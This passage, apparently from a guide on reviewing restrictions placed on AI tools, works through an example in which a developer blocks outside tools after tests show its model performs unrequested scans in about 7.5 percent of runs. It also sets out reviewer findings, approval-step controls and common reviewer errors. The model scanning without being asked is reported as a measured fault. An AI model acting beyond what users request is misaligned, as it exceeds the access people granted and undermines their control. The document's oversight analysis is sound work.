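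The reviewer's powers limit which findings it can make. An American court generally has to let the agency make any decision based on a new reason, and an auditor or evaluator can only recommend a finding.

A reviewer can also give different findings on different parts of a restriction. In the hospital example, the reviewer could accept the ban on dosing and set aside the ban on transcribing notes.

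A reviewer should find a restriction acceptable from now on only if current tests show the danger and the reviewer has looked for milder measures and found none that would work. A plausible memo written after the restriction was imposed is not enough. This finding is the most tempting one for a reviewer who wants to avoid trouble, because it changes nothing. If nobody has run the tests yet, it is usually better to send the decision back, with temporary protection if there is evidence of danger.

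The written finding should identify which decision it covers, because people will treat it as covering more than it does. When the appeals court in Washington upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the other, according to ETV Bharat. The Pentagon's spokesman still said that the Washington ruling "completely validates the Department's position".

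### Finishing the running example

Suppose the review of the developer's cut-off ends on 1 May. The reviewer has searched the executive's messages and found no mention of scanning before 2 March. The reviewer has also asked about a closed file, and the developer says there isn't one.

The tests provide sound but limited evidence of scanning. The rate of unrequested scans was 7.5 percent in both. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, is about 3 to 20 percent for the first test and 4 to 14 percent for the larger second one. If the tests resemble normal use, a customer who uses the feature 1,000 times a month could therefore expect about 40 to 140 unrequested scans. That many scans would be enough to justify some kind of control.

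The developer's argument fails on the comparison with similar systems. The developer kept the feature in its own tool, and nobody has tested whether the model scans less often there. Forty runs in each tool would be too few to find out, but 200 in each would clearly show a large difference. If the model scanned in 15 of the 200 runs in outside tools and 3 of the 200 in the developer's own, the intervals would be about 5 to 12 percent and 0.5 to 4 percent, which don't overlap.

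On why the developer imposed the restriction, the reviewer could write:

> We have not established that scanning was an operative reason for the cut-off. A test ticket shows the developer knew about the scanning on 27 February, but we found nothing connecting the ticket to the decision on 2 March. The developer told customers that capacity was limited, and it kept the feature in its own tool. An internal email discusses a rival's growth, but we found no evidence that it influenced the decision. We therefore make no finding of pretext. We found no record of the national security reason before counsel's letter of 10 April, and we give it no weight as an explanation.

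On whether the developer followed a proper process:

> The process was poor. The developer first wrote down a safety reason on 16 March, two weeks after the cut-off. It cited only capacity in its notice, so the makers of outside tools had no chance to answer the concern about scanning or offer a fix. We found no sign that anyone considered a milder measure. We have not decided whether the developer broke its contracts.

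On whether the restriction is justified now:

> In the latest test, the model scanned without being asked in 7.5 percent of runs (95 percent interval: 4 to 14 percent). This fault justifies a control on the feature in every tool, including the developer's own, but not a lasting block on outside tools alone, because nobody has shown that they are riskier. The developer should change its own tool within a week so that every scan needs the user's approval. The block on outside tools may continue until 31 May, while an independent evaluator tests the feature 200 times in each tool, with and without the approval step. The block then ends for every tool in which the approval step works, unless the developer makes a new decision based on the results. That decision can include any evidence the developer has of a national security risk.

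This finding narrows the restriction and gives it an expiry date. Accepting the original decision would credit the developer with a motive that nobody has proved. Setting the block aside immediately would spread a known fault to more tools, and only sending the decision back would leave that fault uncontrolled in the developer's own tools.

The evaluator's results would then point to the next step:

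| Result without the approval step | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
| Similar scanning rates in both tools | Apply the same control to both |
| Clearly less scanning in the developer's tool | Find out which safeguard makes the difference and offer it to the outside tools, keeping the block only for those that can't match it |
| Clearly less scanning in outside tools | Lift the block and put stricter controls on its own tool |

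The developer may object that the safeguard in its own tool is a trade secret. If so, the developer can publish the standard that outside tools have to meet, and the evaluator can test those tools against it.

### How reviewers get it wrong

Reviewers are as prone to hindsight bias as the officials they judge. A reviewer who learns that a danger never materialised may find the original fear foolish. Telling people to ignore an outcome hardly helps, so the reviewer should hide it from a colleague, who sees only the documents dated up to 2 March, mixed with the other tickets from that week, and writes down which ones seem to call for action. The reviewer can then compare those notes with the conclusions of people who have seen the whole file.

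Reviewers may also reward memos written only to satisfy them, because developers who learn that an early memo helps can produce one for every restriction. Haddon-Cave recalled in his speech that a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Reviewers can ask the engineers whose work a memo cites whether they have seen the memo. They can also read the memos about restrictions that the developer considered and rejected. If no such memos exist, the developer's memos may be a formality that never changes a decision.

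Punishing people for being honest late is also a mistake. Suppose the developer had admitted in March that it cut off outside tools for commercial reasons and took the scanning seriously only afterwards. If that admission leads to a worse finding than a false claim that safety was the reason all along, the next developer will make the false claim. The admission doesn't change the original motive, but the reviewer can still test the new reason as fairly as any other, credit the disclosure in the written finding, and reserve the harshest criticism for people who backdate documents or lie about when they knew something. A regulator that sets penalties can announce that it will reduce them for voluntary corrections, so that developers know this before they decide what to say.

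The most dangerous mistake is to leave a real hazard uncontrolled because the restriction was poorly documented. A reviewer who confirms a serious danger should keep some protection in place while the decision-maker tries again, even if the original decision was indefensible. A reviewer without that power should warn the developer and any regulator without waiting for the final report. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference allowed for this, and he would have published an interim report at once if he had found anything affecting the immediate airworthiness of the remaining Nimrods or the safety of their crews. In the running example, the reviewer should tell the developer about the uncontrolled scanning in its own tool on the day the reviewer notices it, even though the complaint was about everyone else's tools.
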